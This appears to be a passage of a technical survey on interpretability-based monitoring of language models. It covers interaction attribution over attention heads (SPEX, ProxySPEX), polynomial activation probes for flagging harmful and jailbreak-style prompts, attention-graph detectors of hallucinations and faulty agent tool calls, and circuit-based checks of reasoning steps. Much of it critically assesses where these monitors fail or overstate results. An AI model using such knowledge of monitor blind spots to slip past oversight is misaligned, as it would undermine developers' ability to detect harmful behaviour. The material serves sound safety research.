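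Interactions described as "redundancy" can have opposite signs, so a reader comparing papers has to check the formula each one uses. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), which ablated attention heads and MLP neurons in medical language models, uses the word when removing both groups has a smaller effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Backup heads can also be called redundant, but removing a head together with its backup has a larger effect than the sum.

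### The number of possible combinations

Measuring one pair takes only four runs, but a large model has many pairs, and larger groups can have joint effects of their own. The table shows the number of groups among ten heads, among the 96 heads in three layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and among all 1,024 heads of that model.

| Heads | Pairs | Groups of three | Groups of four | Groups of any size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
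| 10 | 45 | 120 | 210 | 1,024 |
| 96 | 4,560 | 142,880 | 3.3 million | about 10²⁹ |
| 1,024 | 523,776 | 178 million | 46 billion | about 10³⁰⁸ |

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) needed 1.7 seconds on one high-end GPU to test one set of ablations on 120 exam questions. At that speed, testing every pair of attention heads in the model would take ten days, and testing every group of three would take more than nine years.

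A faster search is possible if only a few of these joint effects are large and most of the large ones involve few components. Both assumptions often hold, at least approximately. The difficulty is finding the large effects without testing all the others.

### How SPEX finds the large joint effects

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, solved this problem with a method from digital communications. They developed SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, to find which words in a prompt matter jointly, but the mathematics is the same for attention heads. Each run uses a mask $m$, a list with a 1 for every component that stays and a 0 for every component that the researcher removes. SPEX writes the output as a sum over groups $k$ of components:

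$$f(m) = \sum_k (-1)^{\langle m,k\rangle} F(k)$$

This is a Fourier transform for on-off variables, where $\langle m,k\rangle$ is the number of group members that are not ablated. The group's coefficient $F(k)$ is added when that number is even and subtracted when it is odd.

For the two backup heads, the coefficients are 0.70 for the empty group, −0.175 for each head and −0.15 for the pair. The intact model keeps both heads, so their individual coefficients change sign and the output is 0.70 + 0.175 + 0.175 − 0.15 = 0.90. The pair's coefficient is a quarter of the joint effect of −0.60. In a model with more components, four times a pair's coefficient is its joint effect averaged over every on-off setting of the other components.

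SPEX looks for the large coefficients in four steps:

1. It draws eight random patterns of components and combines them in every possible way, which gives 256 masks. After running the model on all of them, it applies a small Fourier transform to the outputs and gets 256 sums. Every group's coefficient goes into exactly one of these sums. If few coefficients are large, many sums contain only one large coefficient.
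2. To find out which group that coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the runs with a chosen set of switches flipped in every mask. The coefficient changes sign if the flipped set includes an odd number of the group's members. For a group made up of heads 3 and 7, flipping head 3 alone reverses the sign, while flipping both leaves it unchanged. The signs from many such flips together identify the group.
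3. The small coefficients in the same sum act as noise and can make some of the signs wrong. SPEX therefore takes its flips from a BCH code, an error-correcting code that engineers designed for noisy channels. A standard decoder can then recover the group despite a few errors.
4. SPEX does all this with three independent sets of patterns, so each group appears in three sums. Once it has identified a group in one sum, it subtracts the coefficient from the other two. That may leave another sum with a single large coefficient, and the process repeats until it can identify no more groups.

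With 100 components, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs, although there are 75 million possible groups of five. It uses these runs to fit a short formula that predicts the model's output for any mask. Kang and colleagues tested such formulas on random masks that SPEX had not used. On long texts, the formulas predicted the output up to 20% better than methods that score each word separately.

*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how scoring words separately can mislead. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, gave the wrong answer 92% of the time to an altered trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. A standard method for scoring single words attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", but replacing them with synonyms made little difference. SPEX found a joint effect among both occurrences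 of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", and replacing all four words brought the failure rate close to zero.

SPEX can fail when many joint effects matter, because the sums then contain several large coefficients at once. Kang and colleagues also warn that SPEX may still need too many runs for models that take a lot of compute, and that people find long lists of joint effects hard to interpret.

### ProxySPEX and its decision trees

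ProxySPEX needs fewer runs because it also relies on the tendency that when a group of components has a large coefficient, its smaller subgroups usually do too. Butler and colleagues checked this on 20 examples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. They took the groups with the largest coefficients, removed one member at a time, and checked whether the remaining group's coefficient was also among the largest. On average, this was true in more than 80% of cases.

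Decision trees are good at learning patterns of this kind. ProxySPEX first runs the language model with random masks and records the outputs. It then fits gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The trees approximate the language model using little compute, and ProxySPEX extracts the coefficients directly from them without running the model again. It keeps only the largest coefficients, and about 200 were enough in Butler and colleagues' tests.

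The backup heads show how a tree contains a joint effect. Suppose that the tree first splits on head 1 and then on head 2. If head 1 is absent, the outputs are 0.20 without head 2 and 0.85 with it. If head 1 is present, they are 0.85 and 0.90. At each split, the method takes half the sum and half the difference of the two branches:

| | Half the sum | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 absent (0.20, 0.85) | 0.525 | −0.325 |
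| Head 1 present (0.85, 0.90) | 0.875 | −0.025 |

The same step at the first split combines the two rows. Half the difference between −0.325 and −0.025 is −0.15, the pair's coefficient. It is large in magnitude because head 2 matters much more when head 1 is removed.

ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. It was only about three times as fast on one model and five times as fast on another, because fitting the trees also takes time. The method does worse when components matter as a group but not individually, because a tree chooses one split at a time and gains nothing from splitting on a component that makes no difference by itself. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness on artificial data.

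### Joint effects among the heads of Llama 3.1 8B

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, and 231 multiple-choice questions on US history from MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark. They measured the effect of ablations on the first 120 questions and tested the results on the other 111.

The experiment covered three groups of layers, each with 96 heads: the first three layers, three in the middle (14 to 16) and the last three. For each group, the team drew 5,000 random sets of heads to keep and set the output of the others to zero. They scaled up the remaining heads in each layer to compensate, then recorded the share of the 120 questions that the model answered correctly. Collecting the data took about two and a half hours per group.

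The team tested whether the joint effects were useful by using them to choose which heads to prune. They compared ProxySPEX with a linear model that scores each head separately, and with the best of 5,000 random choices. ProxySPEX gave the highest accuracy on the test questions in all three groups of layers, at each of three levels of pruning. Pruning sometimes improved the model's accuracy on the task. However, with only 111 test questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 75% is about four points, so small differences between the methods mean little.

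The coefficients also show that heads in the first three layers contributed mostly independently. Joint effects accounted for a larger share in later layers, and most of these came from heads in the same layer. Heads in the same layer cannot receive one another's output, so their joint effects must arise later in the model.

Part of the pattern may come from the method. Scaling up the remaining heads makes each head's effect depend on how many others in its layer are missing, which creates some joint effects within layers. That alone does not explain the increase with depth, because the team scaled the early layers in the same way. Each group also spans only three neighbouring layers, so the experiment could not detect a joint effect between, for example, a head in layer 5 and one in layer 20. A random mask removes about half of the heads in the group, so the coefficients describe a damaged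 model, and two heads may interact differently when everything else is intact.

SPEX and ProxySPEX need thousands of altered runs to describe one prompt or one task, so they are not monitors, which have to score a single unaltered run. They could help a developer choose what to monitor, for example by revealing that a refusal depends on two heads that each look unimportant. Butler and colleagues did not test them on refusal or any other safety behaviour.

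### Multiplying activations at run time

A monitor that cannot switch components off can still use how activations vary from prompt to prompt. Suppose two neurons each take the value +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and a prompt is harmful exactly when their signs agree.

| $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Harmful? | $z_1 + z_2$ | $z_1z_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | 2 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | no | 0 | −1 |
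| −1 | +1 | no | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | yes | −2 | 1 |

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the two values. Whatever the weights, the two harmful cases get opposite scores, and so do the two harmless ones. If one harmful case scores higher than a harmless one, the other harmful case scores lower than the other harmless one by the same margin, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. A well-placed threshold can still classify three of the four cases correctly, but it always misses one kind of harmful prompt or flags one kind of harmless one. The product $z_1z_2$ separates the cases perfectly. This kind of pattern is also hard for ProxySPEX to detect, because neither neuron is informative alone.

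Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built monitors from such products. Their truncated polynomial classifier starts from a linear probe and adds terms for pairs of neurons, groups of three, and so on up to groups of five. Its input $z$ is the residual stream at one layer, averaged over all tokens of the prompt. With pairs only, the score is

$$s = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i + \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, z_i z_j$$

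In the largest model they tested in detail, Gemma 3 27B from Google, $z$ has 5,376 numbers. The pair term alone would need 29 million weights and the term for groups of three 155 billion. Oldfield and colleagues avoid this by building each term from a small number of directions $u_r$:

$$s = w_0 + w \cdot z + \sum_{k=2}^{n}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \lambda_r^{[k]}\big(u_r^{[k]} \cdot z\big)^k$$

The classifier measures how far $z$ points along each direction, raises each result to the power $k$, and adds them with weights $\lambda$. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the entries of $z$, so raising it to a power produces products of those entries. For the two neurons above, the single direction $u = (1, 1)$ is enough. The square $(z_1 + z_2)^2$ is 4 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ, so the score $\tfrac12(z_1+z_2)^2 - 1$ is 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones.

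With $R = 64$ directions per term, the full classifier for Gemma has 1.38 million weights, compared with 5,377 for a linear probe. Using 64 directions cannot represent every possible set of pair weights, but results changed little when the number of directions varied from 32 to 256. Classifiers with a single direction did not reliably beat linear probes.

### Extra computation for ambiguous prompts

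Oldfield and colleagues first fit the linear probe and freeze it, then train the pair term to improve on its score, freeze that too, and continue up to the fifth term. A developer can then stop evaluating after any term and still have a usable score. When the team trained all the terms together, stopping early often gave poor results.

This makes a cascade possible. After each term, the monitor converts the current score into a probability of harm, $\sigma(s)$. It stops if the probability is at most $\tau$ or at least $1-\tau$, and otherwise computes the next term. Suppose $\tau = 0.1$ and the linear part scores a prompt at 0.4, a probability of 0.60. The pair term adds 1.1 and raises the probability to 0.82, which is still between 0.1 and 0.9. The third term adds 0.9 and raises the probability to 0.92, so the monitor stops and flags the prompt. If a prompt has a linear score of −4, its probability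 is 0.02 and the monitor stops before computing the pair term.

On Gemma, the cascade often performed as well as the full classifier while using, on average, only slightly more weights per prompt than the linear probe. This greatly reduces the classifier's compute but saves little compared with the compute Gemma itself uses, since even the full classifier has only about 0.005% as many weights as Gemma and runs once per prompt. A cascade saves much more compute when its second stage is a separate language model, as in the system that Kramár and colleagues tested for Gemini.

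### How much product terms add

The main test used WildGuardMix, a public dataset of about 87,000 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, labeled for harmfulness. People or programs wrote many of the prompts to get around safety measures. Oldfield and colleagues compared the polynomial with a linear probe, a bilinear probe (which uses only products of pairs) and an MLP probe, a small neural network with about as many weights as the polynomial. The scores are F1, in percent, on the test prompts. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of harmful prompts caught.

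| Model | Linear | Bilinear | MLP | Polynomial | Gain over linear | Gain over MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 | 1.35 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 | 1.24 | 0.71 |

The polynomial probe beat the linear probe by 0.9 points on average. The MLP probe, which has no explicit products, beat the linear probe by 0.5 points, so only the remaining 0.3 or so can be due to the polynomial form. On Llama, the simpler bilinear probe did best. The scores are averages over five training runs, but all runs share the same 1,700 test prompts, where one percentage point of accuracy equals 17 prompts.

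The choice of layer matters at least as much. The Llama 3.2 3B results in the table come from layer 16, where the polynomial beat the linear probe by 1.24 points. In a separate comparison of six layers, both probes did best on the validation prompts at layer 12. On the test prompts, the linear probe at that layer scored 84.62 and the polynomial 84.78, a gain of only 0.16 points. The linear probe at layer 12 also scored slightly higher than the polynomial at layer 16.

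The higher terms also seem to fit some patterns that are specific to the training data. On Qwen3, the polynomial probe beat the linear probe by 1.85 points on validation prompts, which came from the same pool as the training prompts, but almost none of that gain remained on the test prompts.

At layer 40 of Gemma, the full polynomial improved most over the linear probe on prompts about individuals' private information and on prompts about stereotypes and discrimination. It was nearly 10 points more accurate in both categories, which overstates the typical benefit. The most encouraging result came when the team tested the same Gemma probes, without retraining, on ToxicChat, a set of 5,083 user prompts. The polynomial wrongly flagged 8.0% of the harmless prompts, compared with 12.5% for the linear probe and 10.1% for a neural-network probe of similar size. It also caught more of the toxic prompts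 than the linear probe did (82% versus 79%), so a higher threshold cannot explain the improvement. The gains were smaller on two other datasets.

Products of neurons also have limited value as explanations. The polynomial with linear and pair terms gave a score of 18.11 to a request for instructions on making a nuclear bomb. Its formula shows exactly how much each pair of neurons contributed, but there are more than 14 million pairs, and the largest contributions Oldfield and colleagues report are about 0.005 each. They acknowledge that such explanations are hard for people to read, and suggest applying the polynomial to interpretable features instead of raw neurons. They also note that additional terms do not always improve the score, that the method still requires a search for a good layer, and that they did not test it with little training data.

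One likely reason the gains are smaller than the two-neuron example suggests is that the language model has already done much of the combining. Its MLP layers are nonlinear, so by the middle of the network a property that depends on two earlier components may have its own direction, which a linear probe can detect. Another possible reason is the averaging over tokens. If one feature is active only on the first half of a prompt and another only on the second half, their averages are the same as if both were active on one half and inactive on the other. The polynomial multiplies the averages, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

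The choice of label also matters, because recognising a harmful request can take less information than predicting whether the model will refuse it, as with models A and B. Oldfield and colleagues leave detecting harm in the model's responses to future work, so their results measure how much product terms help on a task that single activations already handle well.

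## Attention maps read as graphs to catch hallucinations and faulty tool calls

Attention weights preserve information about positions in the text, unlike the averaged activations in Oldfield and colleagues' probes. Several monitors use these weights to detect hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. The evidence comes mostly from open models with 13 billion parameters or fewer.

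### Tokens as nodes and attention weights as edges

For a text of three tokens, one head's attention map might look like this:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 attends to | 1.0 | – | – |
| Token 2 attends to | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |
| Token 3 attends to | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Each row adds up to 1, and the upper right is empty because a token cannot attend to later tokens. Researchers turn the map into a graph by making each token a node and drawing an edge from it to every earlier token, with the attention weight as the edge's strength. Here the edges from tokens 2 and 3 to token 1 each have a strength of 0.6, and the edge from token 3 to token 2 has a strength of 0.2. The weights on the diagonal measure how much each token attends to itself, and researchers assign them to the nodes. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 maps for the same text, so each edge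 has 1,024 weights.

The edges in an attention graph join positions in the text, unlike those in an attribution graph, which join named components. The edge from token 3 to token 1 shows that a head moved information from position 1 to position 3, but not which other component used that information.

Attention weights are only a rough measure of information flow, because a head may copy content that later components do not use. *CausalGaze* (2026) argues that raw attention maps contain so many irrelevant connections that detectors learn misleading patterns from them.

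### Attention to the source and to the answer so far

One of the simplest attention monitors dates from 2024. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, studied contextual hallucinations, where the prompt contains the correct facts but the model still gets them wrong. They suspected that this happens when the model attends too little to the prompt and too much to its own answer. For each head they computed a lookback ratio,

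$$\text{LR} = \frac{A_{\text{prompt}}}{A_{\text{prompt}} + A_{\text{answer}}}$$

where $A_{\text{prompt}}$ is the head's average attention weight per prompt token and $A_{\text{answer}}$ its average weight per token of the answer so far. Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens and the answer has 10. A head that puts 95% of its attention on the prompt has averages of 0.0095 and 0.005, so its ratio is 0.66. If it puts only 60% on the prompt, the averages are 0.006 and 0.04 and the ratio falls to 0.13. Lookback Lens is a logistic regression on the ratios of all heads, averaged over a passage.

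Llama 2 7B Chat generated the training data by writing 1,000 summaries of news articles and answering 2,655 questions about documents, and GPT-4o marked the hallucinated passages. Chuang and colleagues compared Lookback Lens with probes on the model's hidden states and with a text-only entailment model, which checks whether one text follows from another. They trained Lookback Lens and the probes on one task and tested them on the other. When the passages were marked in advance, Lookback Lens had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85, about the same as the best probes. In a more realistic test on windows of eight tokens, it scored 0.66 whichever task it was trained on, and the probes scored 0.56 to 0.59. The entailment model scored 0.57 on summaries and 0.62 on answers.

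The text-only entailment model was harder to beat when the detectors were used to guide Llama's writing. Chuang and colleagues had Llama generate eight candidate continuations at a time and used a detector to choose the best. On a different set of articles, Lookback Lens raised the share of correct summaries from 49.0% to 58.6%, and the entailment model raised it to 59.0%. But the entailment model was trained on about 731,000 examples, while Lookback Lens used about 1,000.

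Chuang and colleagues also moved the detector from Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 13B without retraining it. The larger model has 1,600 heads instead of 1,024, so they ran both models on the same examples and fitted a linear regression that predicts the smaller model's ratios from the larger model's. On question answering with passages marked in advance, the transferred detector scored 0.81, compared with 0.93 for a detector trained on the 13B model. When the task changed as well, it scored 0.74 to 0.78, compared with 0.84 for the 13B detector. The two models belong to the same family, so this is an easy case of transfer.

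*ReDeEP* (2024) examines specific components instead of positions in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. The model can then draw on the documents, using attention heads that copy from them, or on knowledge stored in its MLP layers. When the model knew the true answer, the copying heads used the documents better and the MLP layers added less stored knowledge than in hallucinated answers. ReDeEP combines these two contributions in a regression but doesn't measure how the components affect one another.

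### How CHARM learns from the whole graph

A lookback ratio reduces all the edges from a token to one number per head. Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, built a detector called CHARM that learns from the individual edges. It is a graph neural network, a network that repeatedly updates each node using information from its neighbours. It works in four steps:

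1. Each token becomes a node that carries the attention it pays to itself in every head. The node can also carry the token's activation from one layer. Each edge carries the attention weights of all the heads. CHARM sets weights of 0.05 or less to zero, then drops edges that have no weight left and all edges between two prompt tokens.
2. For each edge from a token $i$ to an earlier token $j$, a small network computes a message from the vector of token $j$, the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ and a mark $p_{ij}$ that shows whether token $j$ belongs to the prompt or the answer.
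3. CHARM averages the messages that reach token $i$, and a second small network combines the average with the token's own vector. CHARM repeats this up to three times, so that information can travel over several edges.
4. A final network turns each token's vector into a hallucination score. To score a whole answer, CHARM averages the vectors first.

With $d_i$ for the number of edges from token $i$ to earlier tokens, the update in steps 2 and 3 is

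$$h_i^{\text{new}} = \text{update}\Big(h_i,\ \frac{1}{d_i}\sum_j \text{message}(h_j, \alpha_{ij}, p_{ij})\Big)$$

Frasca and colleagues proved that a network of this kind can approximate the lookback ratio as closely as desired. In the three-token example, let token 1 be the prompt and tokens 2 and 3 the answer. The message network can put attention to the prompt in one slot and attention to the answer in another, so token 3 receives (0.6, 0) from token 1 and (0, 0.2) from token 2. These add up to (0.6, 0.2), from which the update network can compute the ratio 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. For longer texts, the update network also needs the number of tokens in each group, which it can get by adding up the marks.

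A second proof covers LLM-Check, an earlier detector that averages the logarithm of each token's attention to itself. CHARM can reproduce this score by ignoring the messages. The proofs assume that texts have a maximum length, or that attention weights stay above some minimum. The lookback proof also uses sums of messages and keeps all edges, while the version of CHARM used in the experiments averages messages and drops weak edges. The proofs therefore show what this type of network can represent, but not what the trained detectors learned.

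### How much the graph adds

Frasca and colleagues tested CHARM on Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct. For Llama, they scored single tokens in answers about documents (NQ) and in news summaries (CNN), using data from Chuang and colleagues. For Mistral, they scored whole answers to questions about films (Movies), pronouns whose interpretation can reveal gender bias (WinoBias), and arithmetic (Math). The table gives the AUROC.

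| Test set | Best activation probe | Best earlier attention method | CHARM, attention only | CHARM with layer 24 activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 0.730 | 0.719 | 0.748 | 0.722 |
| CNN | 0.713 | 0.744 | 0.754 | 0.709 |
| Movies | 0.770 | 0.730 | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| WinoBias | 0.766 | 0.741 | 0.704 | 0.778 |
| Math | 0.781 | 0.736 | 0.765 | 0.808 |

The better version of CHARM beat the best competitor on every test set, but by only one to three points. Adding activations improved results on WinoBias and Math but worsened them on NQ and CNN. Frasca and colleagues suggest that when the facts are in the prompt, attention already contains most of the useful information, so the extra inputs give the network more opportunities to learn accidental patterns.

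The activation probes were linear classifiers that each used activations from one layer, while CHARM is a nonlinear network with many more settings to tune, so a version of CHARM without edges is a fairer comparison. On Math, the best linear probe scored 0.781, the version without edges scored 0.806, and the best version of CHARM, with activations from layer 32, scored 0.817. About two-thirds of the gain over the probe did not depend on the graph. The graph mattered more on CNN, where removing the edges lowered the score from 0.754 to 0.708.

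Frasca and colleagues did not test a text-only classifier such as Chuang and colleagues' entailment model, so it is unclear how much CHARM can detect beyond what a careful reader could find in the prompt and answer. On Movies, they compared CHARM with semantic entropy, a method that samples ten more answers and checks whether they agree in meaning. CHARM scored 0.803 and took less than a thousandth of a second per question, while semantic entropy scored 0.701 and took about six seconds.

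Varying the edge threshold partly tests *CausalGaze*'s objection. On NQ, raising the threshold from 0.001 to 0.05 cut the average number of edges from about 198,000 to 15,000 and hardly changed performance. Most connections were therefore unnecessary, but removing them did not noticeably improve the detector.

CHARM also scored lower on new data. When Frasca and colleagues trained it on NQ and tested it on CNN, it scored 0.641, compared with 0.686 for Lookback Lens and 0.634 for an activation probe. When they trained on CNN and tested on NQ, CHARM scored 0.655, the probe 0.638 and Lookback Lens 0.620. CHARM scored about 0.75 on each dataset when it was trained on that dataset. No method transferred best in both directions, even though the language model stayed the same.

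These experiments also cast doubt on some earlier results for activation probes. Chuang and colleagues tested a probe on windows of eight tokens. It scored 0.95 or higher at every layer when trained and tested on summaries or answers from the same set, but only 0.56 to 0.59 on the other task. Frasca and colleagues point out that passages from one answer could be in both the training and the test data. When they put each answer entirely in one or the other and scored single tokens, the best probes reached 0.71 to 0.73.

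### Using the detector on a new language model

CHARM's edges have a separate entry for every head, which is a problem when the language model changes. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) computed the lookback ratios for one hallucinated token in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Both models have 32 layers of 32 heads, but the ratios of heads with the same layer and number had a correlation of only 0.04. For example, head 13 in layer 30 had nearly the highest ratio in Llama but a ratio close to zero in Mistral.

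This is unsurprising, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two heads together with the weights that process their outputs leaves the model's computation unchanged. Bar-Shalom and colleagues therefore designed LEMON so that its score does not depend on the order of the heads in each layer. The average and the maximum over a layer's heads, for example, have this property. LEMON treats shifts between layers similarly, but this is only an approximation, since the order of layers matters.

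In tests on hallucinations and jailbreaks across 16 language models and six datasets, LEMON beat all the baselines on models it had not seen in training. It outperformed the strongest baseline by up to 14 points of AUROC. Matching the heads of different models explicitly and then training a standard classifier worked less well. LEMON can score each token as the model generates it, so a developer can stop an answer midway. This adds less than 8% overhead to generation.

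### Spectral checks on tool calls

An agent acts by making tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs, for example to book an appointment or transfer money. A hallucinated tool call has a valid format but contains a made-up function name or a wrong value. In *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild*, Noël (2026) tries to catch such calls before the agent executes them. He summarises each layer's attention graph with a few numbers instead of training a neural network on the graph.

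The calculation starts by making the graph symmetric, $W = \tfrac12(A + A^\top)$, where $A$ is an attention map, and averaging over all heads in the layer. If every head has the three-token map from above, tokens 1 and 2 have a connection of 0.3, tokens 1 and 3 also 0.3, and tokens 2 and 3 a connection of 0.1. The next step is the graph Laplacian $L = D - W$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the row sums of $W$:

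$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.3 & -0.3 \\ -0.3 & 0.4 & -0.1 \\ -0.3 & -0.1 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 0, 0.5 and 0.9. Each belongs to a pattern of values over the tokens, called an eigenvector, and a larger eigenvalue means the pattern varies more between strongly connected tokens. The eigenvalue 0 belongs to the pattern where all tokens have the same value. The pattern for 0.5 contrasts tokens 2 and 3, which are weakly connected, and the pattern for 0.9 contrasts token 1 with the other two.

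The second-smallest eigenvalue, here 0.5, is the Fiedler value. It measures how well connected the graph is and falls to 0 when the graph splits into separate parts. Noël's other three quantities also use the hidden states, the vectors in the residual stream. Smoothness measures whether strongly connected tokens have similar states:

$$S = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,\|x_i - x_j\|^2}{\lambda_{\max}\sum_i \|x_i\|^2}$$

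where $x_i$ is the state of token $i$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. For simplicity, let each state be a single number. The states (2, 2, 1) give $S = 1 - 0.4/(0.9 \times 9) = 0.95$, while (2, −2, 1) give $S = 1 - 6.0/(0.9 \times 9) = 0.26$.

Noël computes the remaining two quantities by splitting the total squared size of the states among the eigenvectors. Spectral entropy measures how evenly this total is spread across the eigenvectors, and the high-frequency share is the fraction that falls on the upper half of them, here the last two.

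| States | Smoothness | Spectral entropy | High-frequency share |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 1) | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| (2, −2, 1) | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.96 |

Noël expects a hallucinated call to look more like the second row, with lower smoothness and higher entropy. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) measures the curvature of attention graphs and also links hallucination to poor information flow. It found that tokens in hallucinated answers attended too much to themselves or spread their attention thinly over earlier text, especially in the last layer. Noël's method loses some of this detail because it ignores edge direction and weights all heads equally. *HalluZig* (2026) instead uses how the graph changes from one layer to the next.

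### High recall and many false alarms

Noël tested three open models on 1,000 tool calls each, of which 20% to 22% were hallucinated. In his most prominent result, monitoring smoothness at layer 26 of Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.2% of the hallucinated calls. The table adds the share of valid calls that each monitor flagged, calculated from his counts and precision figures (precision is the share of alarms that are correct).

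| Monitor | Hallucinated calls caught | Precision | Valid calls flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, one quantity | 98.2% | 23.6% | 88% | 0.541 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, five, chosen for recall | 97.7% | 34.0% | 53% | 0.789 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, five, chosen for AUROC | 78.8% | 48.9% | 23% | 0.845 |
| Mistral 7B, five, chosen for AUROC | 82.1% | 60.5% | 14% | 0.900 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, five, chosen for AUROC | 82.0% | 56.7% | 16% | 0.875 |

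The monitor with 98.2% recall flagged about 900 of the 1,000 calls. Flagging that many at random would catch about 90% of the hallucinated ones, so this result is close to chance, as the AUROC of 0.541 also indicates. Llama has the lowest AUROC of the three models, yet Noël takes this result as evidence that its hallucinations are unusually easy to detect. The combinations of five quantities perform much better, although even the best one flags one valid call in seven.

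A monitor combining three quantities caught 86.1% of Llama's hallucinated financial tool calls with a precision of 81.0%. That precision is inflated because 61.3% of the calls in the test were hallucinated. The monitor also flagged about a third of the valid calls.

The method, which Noël describes as training-free, doesn't train a classifier but does need 50 to 100 labelled calls to choose the quantities, the layers, the thresholds and whether high or low values should raise an alarm. The thresholds don't carry over to other models or to very different tools. Llama's 32 layers give 128 quantities, and there are about 265 million ways to choose five of them, so a combination can easily look good by chance on a sample this small. One combination of three quantities for Qwen also has two different reported AUROCs, 0.847 in one table and 0.764 in another.

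Noël's comparison with simpler methods is not very demanding. He tested perplexity, which measures how improbable the model found its own output, and got an AUROC of 0.71 for Llama, 0.79 for Mistral and 0.28 for Qwen. He concludes that perplexity is unreliable, but his own method uses labelled calls to choose the direction of each threshold, and doing the same for perplexity would change Qwen's score from 0.28 to 0.72. Smoothness at the best layer, a single spectral quantity, scored 0.76, 0.80 and 0.81, which is one to nine points above perplexity with Qwen's direction reversed. For a trained activation probe, Noël cites results from Healy and colleagues (2026), who used a different setup. A probe trained on the same calls would be a better test of whether the graph improves detection, particularly since three of the four quantities already use activations.

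### Graphs of correlated neurons

He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) used neurons instead of tokens as nodes in *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models*. They studied three open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters that process images and text together. For each layer, they computed how strongly each pair of neurons' activations correlated across all the tokens of an input, and kept at most the strongest 20% of these correlations as edges. They then gave a graph neural network only the edges and the identity of each neuron, not the activations.

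Here the nodes are components, and an edge means that the activity of two components rises and falls together, not that they are linked or have a joint effect. Two neurons can show this pattern because both respond to the same earlier component, even if neither affects the other.

He and colleagues tested hallucination detection on 2,110 examples, half with a correct answer about an image and half with a hallucinated one. The answers came with the dataset, so the models only had to process them. The detector classified 79% to 91% of the test examples correctly, depending on the model. A text-only classifier that averaged word vectors reached 65% to 66%, and one that used only the length of the text reached 50% to 64%.

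These baselines are weak because averaging word vectors removes word order and neither classifier had access to the image. He and colleagues did not test a probe on the activations they used to compute the correlations. They also report the best test result from any point in training, which makes the accuracy look somewhat higher than it would be on new data. They say the experiment shows that the graphs contain information about hallucination, but it should not count as a competitive detection system.

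Their interventions show that the models rely on some highly connected neurons. Setting the 1% of neurons with the strongest total correlations to zero reduced accuracy on questions about images more than removing the most active neurons or random ones. He and colleagues also replaced one neuron's activation with that of a strongly correlated partner. This had little effect, while using the partner's activation with the sign reversed did the most damage. They conclude that the relation between the two neurons matters, but the size of the change may be a simpler explanation. Correlated neurons often have similar values, so copying one to the other changes little and reversing the sign changes a lot.

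## Checking reasoning steps from attribution graphs

An attribution graph is more specific than a graph of correlated neurons. Its nodes include the features that were active on one prompt, and each edge has an estimate of how strongly one feature raised or lowered another's activation. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov et al., 2026) uses these graphs for monitoring. Its method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), builds a graph for each step of a model's written reasoning and uses measurements of the graph to predict whether the step is wrong. The errors in the paper's tests are mistakes in arithmetic and logic rather than misconduct, so the results are only indirectly relevant to safety.

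### Replacing MLP layers with transcoders

Because single neurons rarely have one clear meaning, a map of links between them is hard to read. A transcoder learns to imitate the layer with a much larger set of features, of which only a few are active at a time. If $x$ is the layer's input, the transcoder computes

$$a = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives each feature a value, and JumpReLU keeps the values above a threshold and sets the others to zero. $W_{\text{dec}}$ then converts the remaining values into an estimate $\hat{y}$ of the layer's output $y$. Training minimises the squared error $\|\hat{y} - y\|^2$ plus a penalty for active features.

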